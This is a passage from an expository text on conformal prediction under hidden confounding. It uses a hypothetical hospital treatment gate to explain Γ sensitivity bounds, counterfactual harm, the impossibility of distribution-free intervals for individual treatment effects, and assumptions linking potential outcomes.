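1. Choose Γ. For each calibration patient i on B, compute the lower limit ℓ_i and the upper limit u_i of the weight. For the new patient compute only the upper limit, u_new.
2. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest.
3. For each rank k, give the k smallest scores their lower weights, and give all larger scores and the new patient their upper weights.
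4. Compute F(k), the share of the total weight that belongs to the k smallest scores.
5. Take the smallest k for which F(k) is at least 1 − α. The score at that rank is the margin. If no rank qualifies, the margin is infinite.

This assignment makes F(k) as small as the limits allow, because F(k) rises with the weights on small scores and falls with all the others. In the hospital, it would mean that doctors had withheld B from exactly those patients whose harm the model would have underestimated most.

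Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) independently found an equivalent procedure in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*. It starts with every weight at its lower limit and raises the weights one at a time, beginning with the weight of the largest score, until the raised weights make up a share α of the total. They define the sensitivity model directly through s and do not mention a hidden factor u.

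Suppose the hospital has 200 calibration patients on B, everyone including the new patient has e(x) = 0.25, and α is 0.1. Without hidden confounding all weights are 4, and the margin is the 181st score. With Γ = 2,

F(k) = 2.5k / (2.5k + 7 × (200 − k) + 7),

which first reaches 0.9 at k = 194. The table adds other values of Γ, with invented scores and a predicted upper quantile of 40 for the new patient.

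| Γ | Range of weights | Rank of the margin | Margin | Upper bound on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 181 | 1 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 3 to 5.5 | 190 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 7 | 194 | 8 | 48 |
| 3 | 2 to 10 | 197 | 13 | 53 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 16 | 199 | 24 | 64 |
| 10 | 1.3 to 31 | none | infinite | 100 |

A gate with a limit of 50 allows B if the hospital assumes Γ = 2 but blocks it at Γ = 3. The bound also depends on fewer records as Γ grows. At Γ = 2 only six of the 200 scores lie above the margin, and at Γ = 5 only one does.

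If the propensities are known and the true confounding is no stronger than Γ, coverage is at least 1 − α with any number of records. Estimated propensities can reduce coverage only if they push a lower limit above the true weight or an upper limit below it. For example, if the hospital estimates e(x) as 0.3 instead of 0.25, the computed range at Γ = 2 is about 2.2 to 5.7, which still contains the correct weight of 4 for a patient whose treatment no hidden factor influenced. When the confounding is as strong as Γ permits, the true weight can lie at one of the correct limits, and even a small error in the estimated propensity can then exclude it.

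### A guarantee for most calibration sets

The 90% is again an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Jin and colleagues therefore offer another procedure, which controls coverage for the particular set the hospital has. The hospital chooses a small probability δ. If δ is 5%, coverage over future patients is at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets, given the same assumptions about Γ and the propensities.

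The procedure rescales the weights so that the correct ones average 1 among patients on B, which changes the upper limit from 7 to 1.75. For each candidate margin, it assigns upper weights to the patients on B whose scores exceed the margin. One minus the weighted share of these patients is a pessimistic estimate of coverage. If the share of the remaining patients, calculated with their lower weights, is larger, the procedure uses that instead. It then subtracts an allowance for sampling error and picks the smallest margin for which the result is at least 90%.

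With unlimited data, the share of patients on B above the margin could be 10% / 1.75, or 5.7%. The first procedure would permit only 3.8%, because it ignores the requirement that the correct weights average 1. With few records, however, the sampling allowance can outweigh the gain from this higher share. Under the simplest formula in the paper, the allowance for 200 patients is about 17 percentage points, which leaves no finite margin. The hospital would need about 565 patients to get one. Jin and colleagues use a tighter formula in their experiments.

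They also prove that the second procedure is sharp, meaning that, apart from estimation error, no smaller margin would guarantee 90% coverage for every population whose weights stay within the limits. Some of those populations are inconsistent with the hospital's data, which show how the covariates of patients on B differ from everyone else's. Ruling them out could tighten the bound further. Yin and colleagues do this by requiring the reweighted patients on B to match the whole population on chosen functions of the covariates, such as the average propensity score. In their simulations this shortened the ranges, and coverage stayed at or above the target.

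A sharp bound can still be far too cautious in practice, because it allows for an unrecorded cause that multiplies the odds of treatment by Γ for some patients and divides them by Γ for all the others. Jin and colleagues describe this case as far from what one would expect.

### The Γ-value of a single case

An analyst can ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion about one person, instead of fixing Γ. Patient 3 received B and had a severity of 18. To judge whether A would have been worse, the hospital computes a lower bound on Y(A) from the records of patients on A. Suppose that bound is 27 at Γ = 1, 21 at Γ = 2, and falls to 18 at Γ = 2.6. The patient's Γ-value is 2.6, the smallest confounding strength at which the evidence that B helped disappears.

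Apart from errors at the rate α allows, a Γ-value of 2.6 means that either B spared this patient some harm or the hidden confounding was at least that strong, as Memmesheimer and colleagues note of such results in general. Trying many values of Γ does not raise the error rate, because the ranges only widen as Γ grows. However, the guarantee applies to a patient picked at random, not to a group selected for high Γ-values.

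The same calculation also works for the gate. In the table, the proposal to give B remains acceptable up to a value of Γ between 2 and 3. A doctor can compare that value with what they know about how colleagues choose treatments.

A very large Γ-value can mislead because it partly reflects the number of records. If a patient's observed outcome lies beyond every score in the calibration set, only an infinite range can contain the possibility of no effect. The Γ-value is then the value of Γ at which the margin becomes infinite. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, the second procedure gave all such cases the same large Γ-value. With the hospital's 200 patients and the first procedure, the margin becomes infinite at about Γ = 9.4.

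### Simulations and the student mindset study

Jin and colleagues tested the first procedure with 500, 2,000 and 5,000 calibration cases and either 4 or 20 covariates. A hidden factor caused all the variation in outcomes that the covariates did not explain, and it influenced treatment in nearly the most damaging way that Γ allowed. Over 1,000 runs per setting, coverage stayed above the target at every confounding strength, while coverage for the method that assumed no hidden confounding fell below it. For the second procedure, the 5th percentile of coverage across calibration sets was just above the target, so the procedure was only slightly more cautious than it needed to be.

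Yin and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 covariates and a target of 80%. They also checked for unnecessary width by shrinking every range around its centre. Coverage dropped below 80% once the ranges had lost about 10% of their width, or 15% when random variation differed between people. In all these experiments the procedure received the true value of Γ, so the results show that the calculation works but not how to choose Γ.

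The data for the student mindset study are based on a randomised trial, in American schools, of an intervention that taught students that ability can grow. Ai and Ren (2024) explain in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that other researchers used the trial's results to build an observational data set with similar characteristics. It contains 10,391 students, of whom 3,384 received the intervention. For each treated student in a test sample, Jin and colleagues computed a Γ-value, at 90% confidence, for the claim that the intervention had improved that student's academic performance.

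In the run they highlight, 7.2% of the students had Γ-values above 2. Averages over repeated random splits of the data were as follows.

| Claim about the student | Γ | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention helped | 1 | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| The intervention helped | 2 | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| The intervention helped | 3 | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| The intervention did harm | 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
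| The intervention did harm | 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Jin and colleagues read this as robust evidence that some students benefited, but the formal guarantee is weaker. It limits wrong claims to 10% of all treated students, and at Γ = 2 the procedures claimed a benefit for fewer than 10% of them, so every one of those claims could be wrong without violating the guarantee. At Γ = 1, about half of the claims would have to be right. The imbalance between benefit and harm suggests that some benefits were real, although confounding in one direction could also have contributed. In simulations where effects varied between people, none of the claims of benefit were false, which suggests that the real error rate is often far below the limit.

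### Choosing Γ

The guarantee is conditional on Γ, but the data cannot be used to determine Γ or to test ignorability. Jin and colleagues note that recent analyses usually consider values between 1 and 5, and that Cornfield treated 9 as implausible. In one analysis they mention, a value below 3 was enough to overturn a conclusion about an average effect.

Analysts usually justify a value of Γ by benchmarking. They remove one recorded covariate, estimate the propensity scores again, and measure how much the odds of treatment change. If leaving out kidney function changes a patient's odds by a factor of 1.8, an unrecorded covariate of similar importance might do the same. Yin and colleagues applied this method to 1,107 people in an American health survey to study whether eating a lot of fish raises mercury in the blood. The changes in odds suggested a plausible range for Γ of 1 to 3. At 80%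 coverage, there was fairly strong evidence of increased mercury for some individuals up to about Γ = 2, so the conclusion holds over only part of the plausible range.

Benchmarks can also undermine a result. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) examines hospital records on right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor it. If there is no hidden confounding, the procedure appears to reduce survival. But leaving the sepsis diagnosis out of the analysis changed the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.63, and most recorded covariates had benchmarks above the value of Γ that would explain away the harm. The paper concludes that the records do not establish that the procedure lowers survival at 30 days.

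Γ is still partly a guess after benchmarking, because an unrecorded factor need not resemble the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks for its own sensitivity parameters do not limit the actual confounder without the strong assumption that it is comparable to the observed covariates. For the marginal model, *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) describes this as assuming that leaving out the hidden factor causes the same worst error for any individual as leaving out the observed factor it is compared with. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) constructs a case, for a related model, in which a researcher correctly judges how a hidden factor compares with a recorded one and the benchmark still understates the bias.

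*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison into the model, so that Γ becomes the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding. A value of 1 means the hidden factors matter no more than the recorded ones chosen for comparison. Readers may find this easier to judge, but the result depends on which covariates the analyst chooses.

The better reply to the objection is that assuming ignorability is also a guess about Γ, since it sets Γ to 1, the least cautious value. An analyst can also avoid picking a value by reporting a Γ-value, which is the value of Γ at which a conclusion changes. This works well for a published study, whose readers can form their own view. But a gate has to allow or block the treatment, so someone must decide in advance how much hidden confounding it should withstand.

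Jin and colleagues suggest calibrating Γ with a small experiment, although they leave the method to future work. If the hospital randomised a few hundred willing patients between A and B, it would see Y(B) for people whom its doctors would normally have given A. A 90% bound that failed for 20% of the patients randomised to B would be a sign that Γ was too low, provided the volunteers resembled the hospital's other patients.

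### Limiting hidden confounding on average

Γ is a limit for every patient, so a few extreme cases can make it useless. Jin, Ren and Zhou give an example in which the hidden factor u is normally distributed and multiplies the odds of treatment by e^(δu), where δ > 0. A normal variable has no largest value, so no finite Γ is correct, even though nearly all patients have moderate values of u and the overall effect is small.

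Their alternative, the f-sensitivity model, limits the average distortion. An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging a function f of the ratio between them. The model assumes that, for nearly every record x, the average of f applied to the odds ratio is at most a number ρ, so the distributions of outcomes under B for patients who received A and for patients who received B differ by at most ρ in f-divergence.

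Ai and Ren turned this model into a conformal method. They keep the weights 1/e(x) and raise the quantile level from 1 − α to a higher level β. For the best-known f-divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, β is the solution above 1 − α of

(1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] + α ln[α/(1 − β)] = ρ.

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, β is about 0.937. In the example with 200 equally weighted patients, the margin moves from the 181st score to the 189th.

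In simulations with a true ρ of 0.01, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of the 90% target, while Ai and Ren's method met it almost exactly when given the true ρ. Ai and Ren also created hidden confounding in a partly simulated version of the mindset data by deleting two covariates. Their method stayed close to its 80% target over a wide range of ρ, while the other two methods again fell short.

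An average limit protects less well against rare harms. With ρ = 0.01, hidden confounding can raise a failure rate from 6.3% to 10%, about 1.6 times as high, or from 0.16% to 1%, about six times as high. Under the marginal model with Γ = 2, no outcome can become more than twice as common, however rare it is. This is a reason to use Γ in a gate that guards against rare and severe outcomes, even though the bounds are wider. Γ is also easier to discuss with doctors, who may have an opinion on whether a patient's appearance could double the odds of treatment but probably have none about a divergence of 0.01. Ai and Ren suggest estimating ρ from a small sample of the target population with known outcomes, or reporting results for several values of ρ.

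### Why a larger Γ does not help with missing overlap

The upper limit on the weight is 1 + Γ(1 − e(x))/e(x). For every Γ, including 1, it grows without bound as e(x) approaches 0. Allowing for hidden confounding raises the minimum propensity a patient needs for a finite margin. Suppose the 200 calibration patients still have e(x) = 0.25 and α is 0.1, but patients like the new one seldom receive B. The minimum propensity rises from 1.1% at Γ = 1 to 3.5% at Γ = 2 and 6.5% at Γ = 3.

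Ai and Ren's variant also uses the weight 1/e(x), so it fails in the same way. Both approaches use the outcomes of people who received the treatment to bound the outcomes of everyone else, allowing for differences between the two groups. Treatment C has no such outcomes to use, so no choice of Γ or ρ gives it a finite bound.

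## Harm as a bad outcome and harm as being made worse off

So far, the gate has compared bounds on Y(B) with a fixed limit of 50. This treats harm as a bad outcome, so B harms a patient if Y(B) > 50. Harm can also mean being made worse off than under an alternative. If the alternative is treatment A, B harms a patient when Y(B) > Y(A). The two definitions often conflict, as four invented patients show. A severity of 100 means death.

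| Patient | Y(A) | Y(B) | Bad outcome on B? | Worse off on B than on A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | yes | no |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | no | yes |
| 7 | 90 | 60 | yes | no |
| 8 | 30 | 70 | yes | yes |

Patient 5 dies on B but would have died on A too. Patient 7 does badly on B but would do much worse on A, and a gate with a limit of 50 would block B even though it is the better treatment for them. The same gate would allow B for patient 6, whose illness would be mild on A but fairly serious on B. No real patient's record would contain the severity on both treatments.

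### Comparing with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) express the comparison as a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They choose a default action, such as no treatment or the usual one. The harm of an action is the expected value of max{0, U(default) − U(action)}, where U measures how well the same person fares under each. People whom the action helps count as zero, so their gains cannot cancel other people's losses. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

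In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. The second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. The first drug never kills anyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0. Half of the 20% whom the second drug kills would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1. The survival rates are equal because the second drug also saves more people who would have died, with a benefit of 0.4 compared with 0.3.

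Richens and colleagues make a decision-maker avoid harm by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where a larger λ means greater reluctance to cause harm. They applied this to a model of how symptoms respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The result depends on the model, which specifies how the same patient would respond to every dose, including none, and no trial could observe all of those responses.

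They also prove a theorem about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. If people care at all about outcomes, then for any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise would make the highest-scoring action more harmful than another action that is at least as good for the person overall. The theorem does not show that such changes are likely.

Patient 5 is a difficult case for any simple comparison of outcomes. Suppose an allergic reaction to B kills them on Monday, and on A the disease would have killed them on Tuesday. Y(A) and Y(B) are both 100, so comparing them shows no harm, although most people would think that B harmed them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle such cases with a more refined notion of causation. They define an action as harming someone if the outcome is worse than a default level,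 roughly what the person could reasonably expect, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, they change the action while holding some of the actual facts fixed. The disease did not kill patient 5. If we hold that fixed and remove B, the patient lives, so B caused the death and harmed them. If B had instead failed to work and the disease had killed the patient, removing B would change nothing, so B would not have harmed them. Y(A) and Y(B) are 100 in both cases, so whether B harmed the patient depends on how the patient died.

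The default level separates harm from a failure to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been even worse. A self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a deadlier collision harms its passenger, but the harm is not strict if those were the only two options.

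Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never harm anyone on Richens and colleagues' basic definition, even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition, which is based on causation, sometimes finds harm in harmless actions and is too hard to compute outside small models, for example when choosing among continuous doses. The causal definition seems better for assigning blame after a death. The simpler comparison suits a gate better, because a gate acts before the event and rarely has information about the mechanism.

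Researchers disagree about whether decisions should depend on counterfactual harm. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) contrasts it with interventionist harm, which uses only what experiments can reveal about outcomes under each action, and notes that when the outcome is death, policies that minimise counterfactual harm generally let more people die. Suppose the riskier drug above cured 84% of patients and killed 16%. It would save four more lives per hundred than the safer drug, but its harm would be 0.08. With λ = 1 its score is 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, below the safer drug's 0.80, so the harm-averse choice is the safer drug, and four more patients per hundred die. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), a reply to critics, concludes that supporters and opponents of counterfactual harm will make the same decisions in uncontroversial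 settings, but a choice between fewer deaths and fewer deaths caused by treatment is controversial.

### The share of patients who would be worse off

Suppose the hospital accepts the comparison and wants to know how many patients B would harm. It runs a perfect randomised trial with unlimited patients, in which 20% of those on A and 10% of those on B have a severity above 50. For now, a patient is "worse off" if their severity would be above 50 on B but not on A.

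| | Y(B) at most 50 | Y(B) above 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(A) at most 50 | well on either: 70–80% | worse off on B: 0–10% | 80% |
| Y(A) above 50 | better off on B: 10–20% | bad on either: 0–10% | 20% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The trial determines what share of patients do badly on A and what share do badly on B, but not what share would do badly on both treatments, only A, only B, or neither. The results would be the same whether B rescues half of the patients who would have done badly on A and hurts nobody, or rescues all of them and hurts a different 10% of patients.

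Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of patients made worse off. Let a(x) and b(x) be the rates of severity above 50 on A and B among patients with covariates x. The share lies between the average of max{0, b(x) − a(x)} and the average of min{1 − a(x), b(x)}, and every value in between is compatible with the data.

Covariates can narrow this range. Suppose half the patients have healthy kidneys, with rates of 2% on A and 8% on B, and the rest have rates of 38% and 12%. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%. But B must harm at least 6% of the patients with healthy kidneys, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 3% of all patients. The upper bound remains 10%, and would fall only if some group's two rates added up to more than 100%.

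The range shrinks to a single number only if, for nearly every kind of patient, one of the treatments always gives the same result. Kallus also considers a policy that gives each kind of patient the treatment with the better average result. The data can never rule out that this policy gives nobody the wrong treatment, but they can almost never confirm it.

In practice the range can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that between 4% and 72% of borrowers would face higher costs if pawnshops had to use a structured repayment schedule. If each borrower would keep the same place in the ranking of outcomes under both schemes, an assumption called rank invariance, about 90% would gain. This more precise and favourable estimate depends on the assumption, which the data cannot test.

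The same uncertainty limits predictions for individuals. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, code the effect as −1 for someone the treatment hurts, 0 for no change and 1 for someone it helps. If recovery rates in both arms of a trial lie between 5% and 95%, only the interval from −1 to 1 is valid at 95% confidence regardless of how a patient's outcomes under the two arms are related. The hospital's trial meets this condition, because 80% of patients in one arm and 90% in the other avoided a severity above 50. At 90% confidence, however, the interval can exclude −1, because at most 10% of patients can be worse off.

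For a continuous score, any interval valid for every such link must stretch from a low value of one outcome minus a high value of the other to a high value of the first minus a low value of the second. Suppose the 10% and 90% quantiles of severity are 10 and 60 on A, and 5 and 50 on B. A 90% interval for Y(B) − Y(A) must then include both 5 − 60 = −55 and 50 − 10 = 40. More data would make the estimate of the average effect more precise but would not shorten this interval.

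### Intervals for patients with one known outcome, or none

The difference between a patient's two outcomes is easier to estimate for past patients than for new ones because one of the outcomes is known. Patient 3 had a severity of 18 on B. If the weighted method gives a 90% range of 22 to 62 for Y(A), then the range for Y(B) − Y(A) is from 18 − 62 = −44 to 18 − 22 = −4. This range has the same coverage as the range for Y(A) because Y(B) is known.

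Patient 4 has not received either treatment yet. For such patients, Lei and Candès describe a naive method that computes a 95% range for each outcome and combines the extremes. If the ranges are 10 to 60 for Y(A) and 5 to 45 for Y(B), the combined interval for the effect is −55 to 35. Each range misses the true value at most 5% of the time, so the combined interval misses at most 10% of the time. It is usually too wide, because it allows for the patient having the best outcome on one treatment and the worst on the other.

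Their alternative is a nested method, which first builds intervals for past patients and then learns to predict those intervals for new ones.

1. Split the records into two parts. On the first part, fit the weighted ranges for Y(A) and Y(B).
2. For each patient in the second part, combine the known outcome with the range for the missing one, as for patient 3. This gives an interval C for the patient's effect, which is wrong at most a share α of the time.
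3. Treat these intervals as data and predict them from the covariates.

The exact version adds a second conformal step. It fits models for the lower and upper ends of C, measures how far each C in held-out records extends beyond its predicted interval, and widens the prediction until it contains a new patient's C with probability at least 1 − γ. The total error rate is then at most α + γ, for example 10% when both are 5%. The inexact version omits this step and fits a quantile of each end, such as the 40% quantile of the lower end and the 60% quantile of the upper end. It has no coverage guarantee.

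Lei and Candès compared the methods on simulated data based on the student mindset study, with 1,000 training records and a 95% target. The naive and exact methods both produced intervals that were longer than necessary. The inexact method, used with conformal ranges, met the target with much shorter intervals.

*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) shows with a simple example that this success does not generalise. Both outcomes are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a fair coin assigns the treatment, and the covariates are irrelevant. For a past patient, only the missing outcome is uncertain, so a correct 90% interval for the effect extends 1.645 on either side of its centre. The centres vary from patient to patient but average zero, so regressing the ends of these intervals on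 the covariates gives −1.645 to 1.645 for every new patient. But both of a new patient's outcomes are unknown, so the effect has a standard deviation of √2, and this interval covers it only 75.5% of the time, however many records are used. Fitting the 40% quantile of the lower ends and the 60% quantile of the upper ends instead would widen the interval to about ±1.90, which still covers only 82%.

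### Conformal meta-learners

A meta-learner is a method for combining ordinary prediction models into an estimate of the average effect for people with given covariates. *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan, 2023) applies conformal prediction to such an estimate. Since nobody's true effect is known, the method uses a pseudo-outcome, a number computed from the record whose average equals the average effect. It assumes that the propensity score is known.

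Suppose a coin flip assigns each patient to A or B. For one patient, the models predict a severity of 30 on A and 22 on B, so the predicted effect is 22 − 30 = −8. The patient is assigned to B and has a severity of 18. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome adds the prediction error, 18 − 22 = −4, divided by the propensity of 0.5, which gives −8 − 8 = −16. For a patient on A, the error divided by the propensity is subtracted instead. The method fits a model to these pseudo-outcomes and calibrates its errors on held-out ones in the usual way.

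This guarantees coverage of new pseudo-outcomes, but not of new effects. The intervals also cover new effects at the promised rate if errors measured against pseudo-outcomes tend to be at least as large as errors measured against true effects. Alaa and colleagues prove that a weaker form of this condition holds for the doubly robust version, so its intervals are valid at every error rate below some threshold α*. But α* depends on the unknown distribution. Tao and colleagues find that α* can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the propensity and both average outcomes are known exactly, so a hospital that picks an error rate of 0.1 cannot tell whether the guarantee applies.

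*Conformal Convolution and Monte Carlo Meta-learners for Predictive Inference* (2024) builds a full predictive distribution for the effect and reports that assumptions about the noise in the two outcomes can change coverage significantly. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that the Monte Carlo version is faster to compute but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

### The impossibility theorem

Tao and colleagues ask whether any method could do better using only the standard assumptions. Their theorem has six premises.

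1. Patients are independent draws from one population, and outcomes can be any real number.
2. Ignorability holds.
3. Overlap holds with some margin: every propensity lies between c and 1 − c for some c > 0, which may differ from one population to another.
4. The method uses only the past records, the new patient's covariates and, if it likes, random numbers. It does not receive the true propensities.
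5. Its prediction set contains the new patient's effect with probability at least 1 − α in every population that satisfies the first three premises.
6. At least one covariate, such as blood pressure, varies continuously.

It follows that, for any number chosen in advance, the set must contain that number with probability at least 1 − α. A 90% set must include an effect of 1,000 at least 90% of the time, and also an effect of −1,000, whatever the data look like. Its average length is therefore infinite. If the guarantee is uniform over populations, the same conclusion holds in the limit of unlimited data.

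The proof extends the guarantee to populations it was not meant to cover, starting with those that lack overlap. If a coin flip decides the treatment for a tiny fraction of patients in such a population, the resulting population has overlap, so the guarantee applies to it. The two populations are almost indistinguishable, so the guarantee must also hold for the original.

The next step is to remove the ignorability assumption. The argument starts from a population with hidden confounding and divides the range of blood pressure into a huge number of equally likely intervals. It then constructs populations in which the interval, together with the recorded covariates, completely determines the treatment. Ignorability holds in each of them because nothing unrecorded influences the choice of treatment. If no two sampled patients share an interval, a random mixture of these populations produces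 exactly the same data as the confounded one. Among 1,000 patients there are about 500,000 pairs, so with 500 million intervals the chance that any pair shares one is at most about 0.1%, and more intervals make it smaller. The guarantee must therefore hold under confounding too.

The last step fills in the missing outcomes. For any number y, we can give each patient on B a Y(A) equal to their severity minus y, and each patient on A a Y(B) equal to their severity plus y. The records are unchanged, but everyone's effect is now exactly y. A set that covers the effect 90% of the time in this population must contain y 90% of the time. Since the records are the same, it must also contain y 90% of the time in the original population.

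The continuous covariate matters more than the theorem suggests. Tao and colleagues prove that average length is infinite even without a continuous covariate, but their proof relies on samples in which every patient happened to receive the same treatment. If a fair coin decided treatment for 100 patients, all of them would receive A in about one of every 10³⁰ samples. A prediction set that was infinite only in such samples would have infinite average length and still be useful. If there were no covariates, ignorability would make the treatment groups comparable, and the naive method could combine two ordinary conformal ranges. The same method works within a few coarse groups of patients, provided that doctors' choices depend only on which group a patient is in.

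The hospital's severity scale runs from 0 to 100, so no interval can be infinite. A missing severity could still be anything in that range, so the filling-in step works in a weaker form, and the resulting intervals would have to be very wide.

### Why known propensities escape the theorem

Lei and Candès give a finite-sample guarantee for the naive and exact nested methods when the propensities are known. This does not contradict the theorem, because knowing the propensities violates its fourth premise. The proof needs populations in which treatment switches abruptly from one narrow range of blood pressure to the next. In a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip, the hospital knows that the propensity is 0.5 everywhere, so its method does not have to be valid in those populations. Tao and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to procedures that use a known propensity.

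Outside a trial, the hospital needs an assumption that rules out such erratic treatment choices, for example that propensities change smoothly enough to estimate. As with bounds on Y(B) alone, an accurate outcome model can replace this assumption, and the guarantee is only approximate.

Knowing the propensities removes the need for infinite intervals, but it does not show how Y(A) and Y(B) are related. Zhang and Richardson's intervals are wide even though they assume a perfect trial. To get shorter ones, the hospital has to assume something about that relationship.

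Tao and colleagues offer one such method, called Split-Pair. It assumes that the two outcomes are independent among patients with the same covariates, and that the random variation around each average is the same for every kind of patient. It estimates the average outcomes on one part of the data. In the other part, it randomly pairs patients on B with patients on A and takes the difference between their prediction errors. The spread of these differences gives the interval around the predicted effect. Coverage approaches the target as the data grow, if the estimated averages become accurate everywhere.

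In their simulations, when the two outcomes varied independently, Split-Pair met its target in all four settings, while the exact nested method was often even more cautious than the naive one. With a correlation of −0.5, both Split-Pair and the inexact nested method fell short of the target. With a correlation of −1 and 90% of patients treated, coverage of the inexact method and two meta-learners was well below target over a wide range of error rates. In a final test, the propensity alternated sharply across a fine checkerboard of covariates, and every method failed, including the naive and exact ones, because they could not estimate the weights.

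The simulations use deliberately hard cases. Patients who do unusually badly on one treatment probably tend to do badly on another too, so strong negative correlations are unlikely in most hospitals. The simulations are therefore good evidence that no method is safe everywhere, but weak evidence about how often the methods fail in practice.

### Assuming how the two outcomes go together

The correlation between one person's potential outcomes is called cross-world dependence because the outcomes belong to different possible worlds. To calculate its effect in a simple case, suppose that among patients with the same record, severity averages 40 on A and 35 on B, and that the two outcomes are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 10.

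| Correlation between Y(A) and Y(B) | Central 90% range of Y(B) − Y(A) | Patients worse off on B | Patients with Y(B) above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −38 to 28 | 40% | 7% |
| 0 | −28 to 18 | 36% | 7% |
| 0.5 | −21 to 11 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.9 | −12 to 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | −5 exactly | 0% | 7% |

Every row fits the same trial data. The share of patients made worse off ranges from 0% to 40%, while the share with a bad outcome stays the same.

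*Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) makes this correlation, ρ, an explicit input. Most methods predict a past patient's missing outcome from covariates alone, even though the known outcome also carries information about the patient. Bodik's method adds to that prediction ρ times the known outcome minus its predicted value, with this difference rescaled if the two outcomes differ in spread. It also multiplies the width of the prediction range by √(1 − ρ²).

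For patient 3, suppose the predicted severity on B was 28, ten points above the actual severity, and the ordinary range for Y(A) is 42 ± 20. With ρ = 0.6 and equal spreads, the prediction for Y(A) falls by 0.6 × 10 to 36, and the half-width shrinks from 20 to 16. The new range is 20 to 52, compared with the ordinary range of 22 to 62. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary range, and setting ρ = 1 treats the missing outcome as the known one plus a fixed shift.

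If the assumed dependence is right, coverage approaches the target among patients with the same covariates and the same known outcome, not just on average across all patients. But Bodik proves that the data cannot determine this prediction. Even a correct correlation is not enough, because the method also requires the full form of the dependence, which it assumes is Gaussian.

Bodik therefore treats ρ much as other analysts treat Γ, and recommends reporting results over a plausible range. Unrecorded traits such as general resilience affect both outcomes, so ρ is usually positive. Bodik cites estimates from more than 30 real data sets, all positive and typically above 0.5. Richer records on some patients can narrow the range, as in a data set on twins where the estimated bounds were 0.5 and 0.7. Using ρ to predict the missing outcome helps when reviewing a decision afterwards, because the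 other outcome is known. A gate has no known outcome, so it could use ρ only to judge the spread of the effect.

### Controlling counterfactual harm in decision support

Sometimes an assumption about the link is plausible enough to act on. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that helps an expert classify something, such as a medical image, by giving a short list of labels from which the expert must choose. This can raise average accuracy, but it harms a case if the expert would have been right alone and is wrong with the list.

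The main assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that shortening a list never causes an expert to make a mistake as long as the correct label stays on it. An expert who would pick the right label from ten options would also pick it from any five that include it. Harm can then occur only when the expert would have been right alone and the list leaves out the correct label. The developers can count such cases using records of experts working without the software, because they can compute which list it would have shown.

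Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to limit an average loss instead of a miss rate. It identifies list settings that keep average harm below a chosen level, without anyone having to use the software first. Straitouri and colleagues tested this with real predictions from two studies of human experts and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

The assumption replaces the missing outcome. No experiment can verify it, because it is about what the same expert would do on the same case with two different lists. An experiment can test a weaker version, which requires only that experts succeed at least as often on average with the shorter list. This version gives a range for harm instead of a single number. Suppose that in 4% of cases experts working alone choose the correct label but the list would omit it, and in another 15% they choose a wrong label but the list would include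 the correct one. Harm is then at least 4%. It is at most 19%, because when the list includes the correct label, experts make no more errors with it than they would alone, and at worst all of those errors are in cases they would have gotten right alone. A developer who wants harm below 10% could therefore certify this system only by relying on the untestable assumption.

For treatments, the corresponding assumption would be that B never hurts a patient who would have done well on A. Straitouri and colleagues have a reason for their assumption, since removing wrong answers from a list rarely confuses an expert. But a drug can easily have side effects in people who were doing well, and assuming it doesn't would presuppose what a safety check is meant to test.

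### The kind of harm a gate can calibrate

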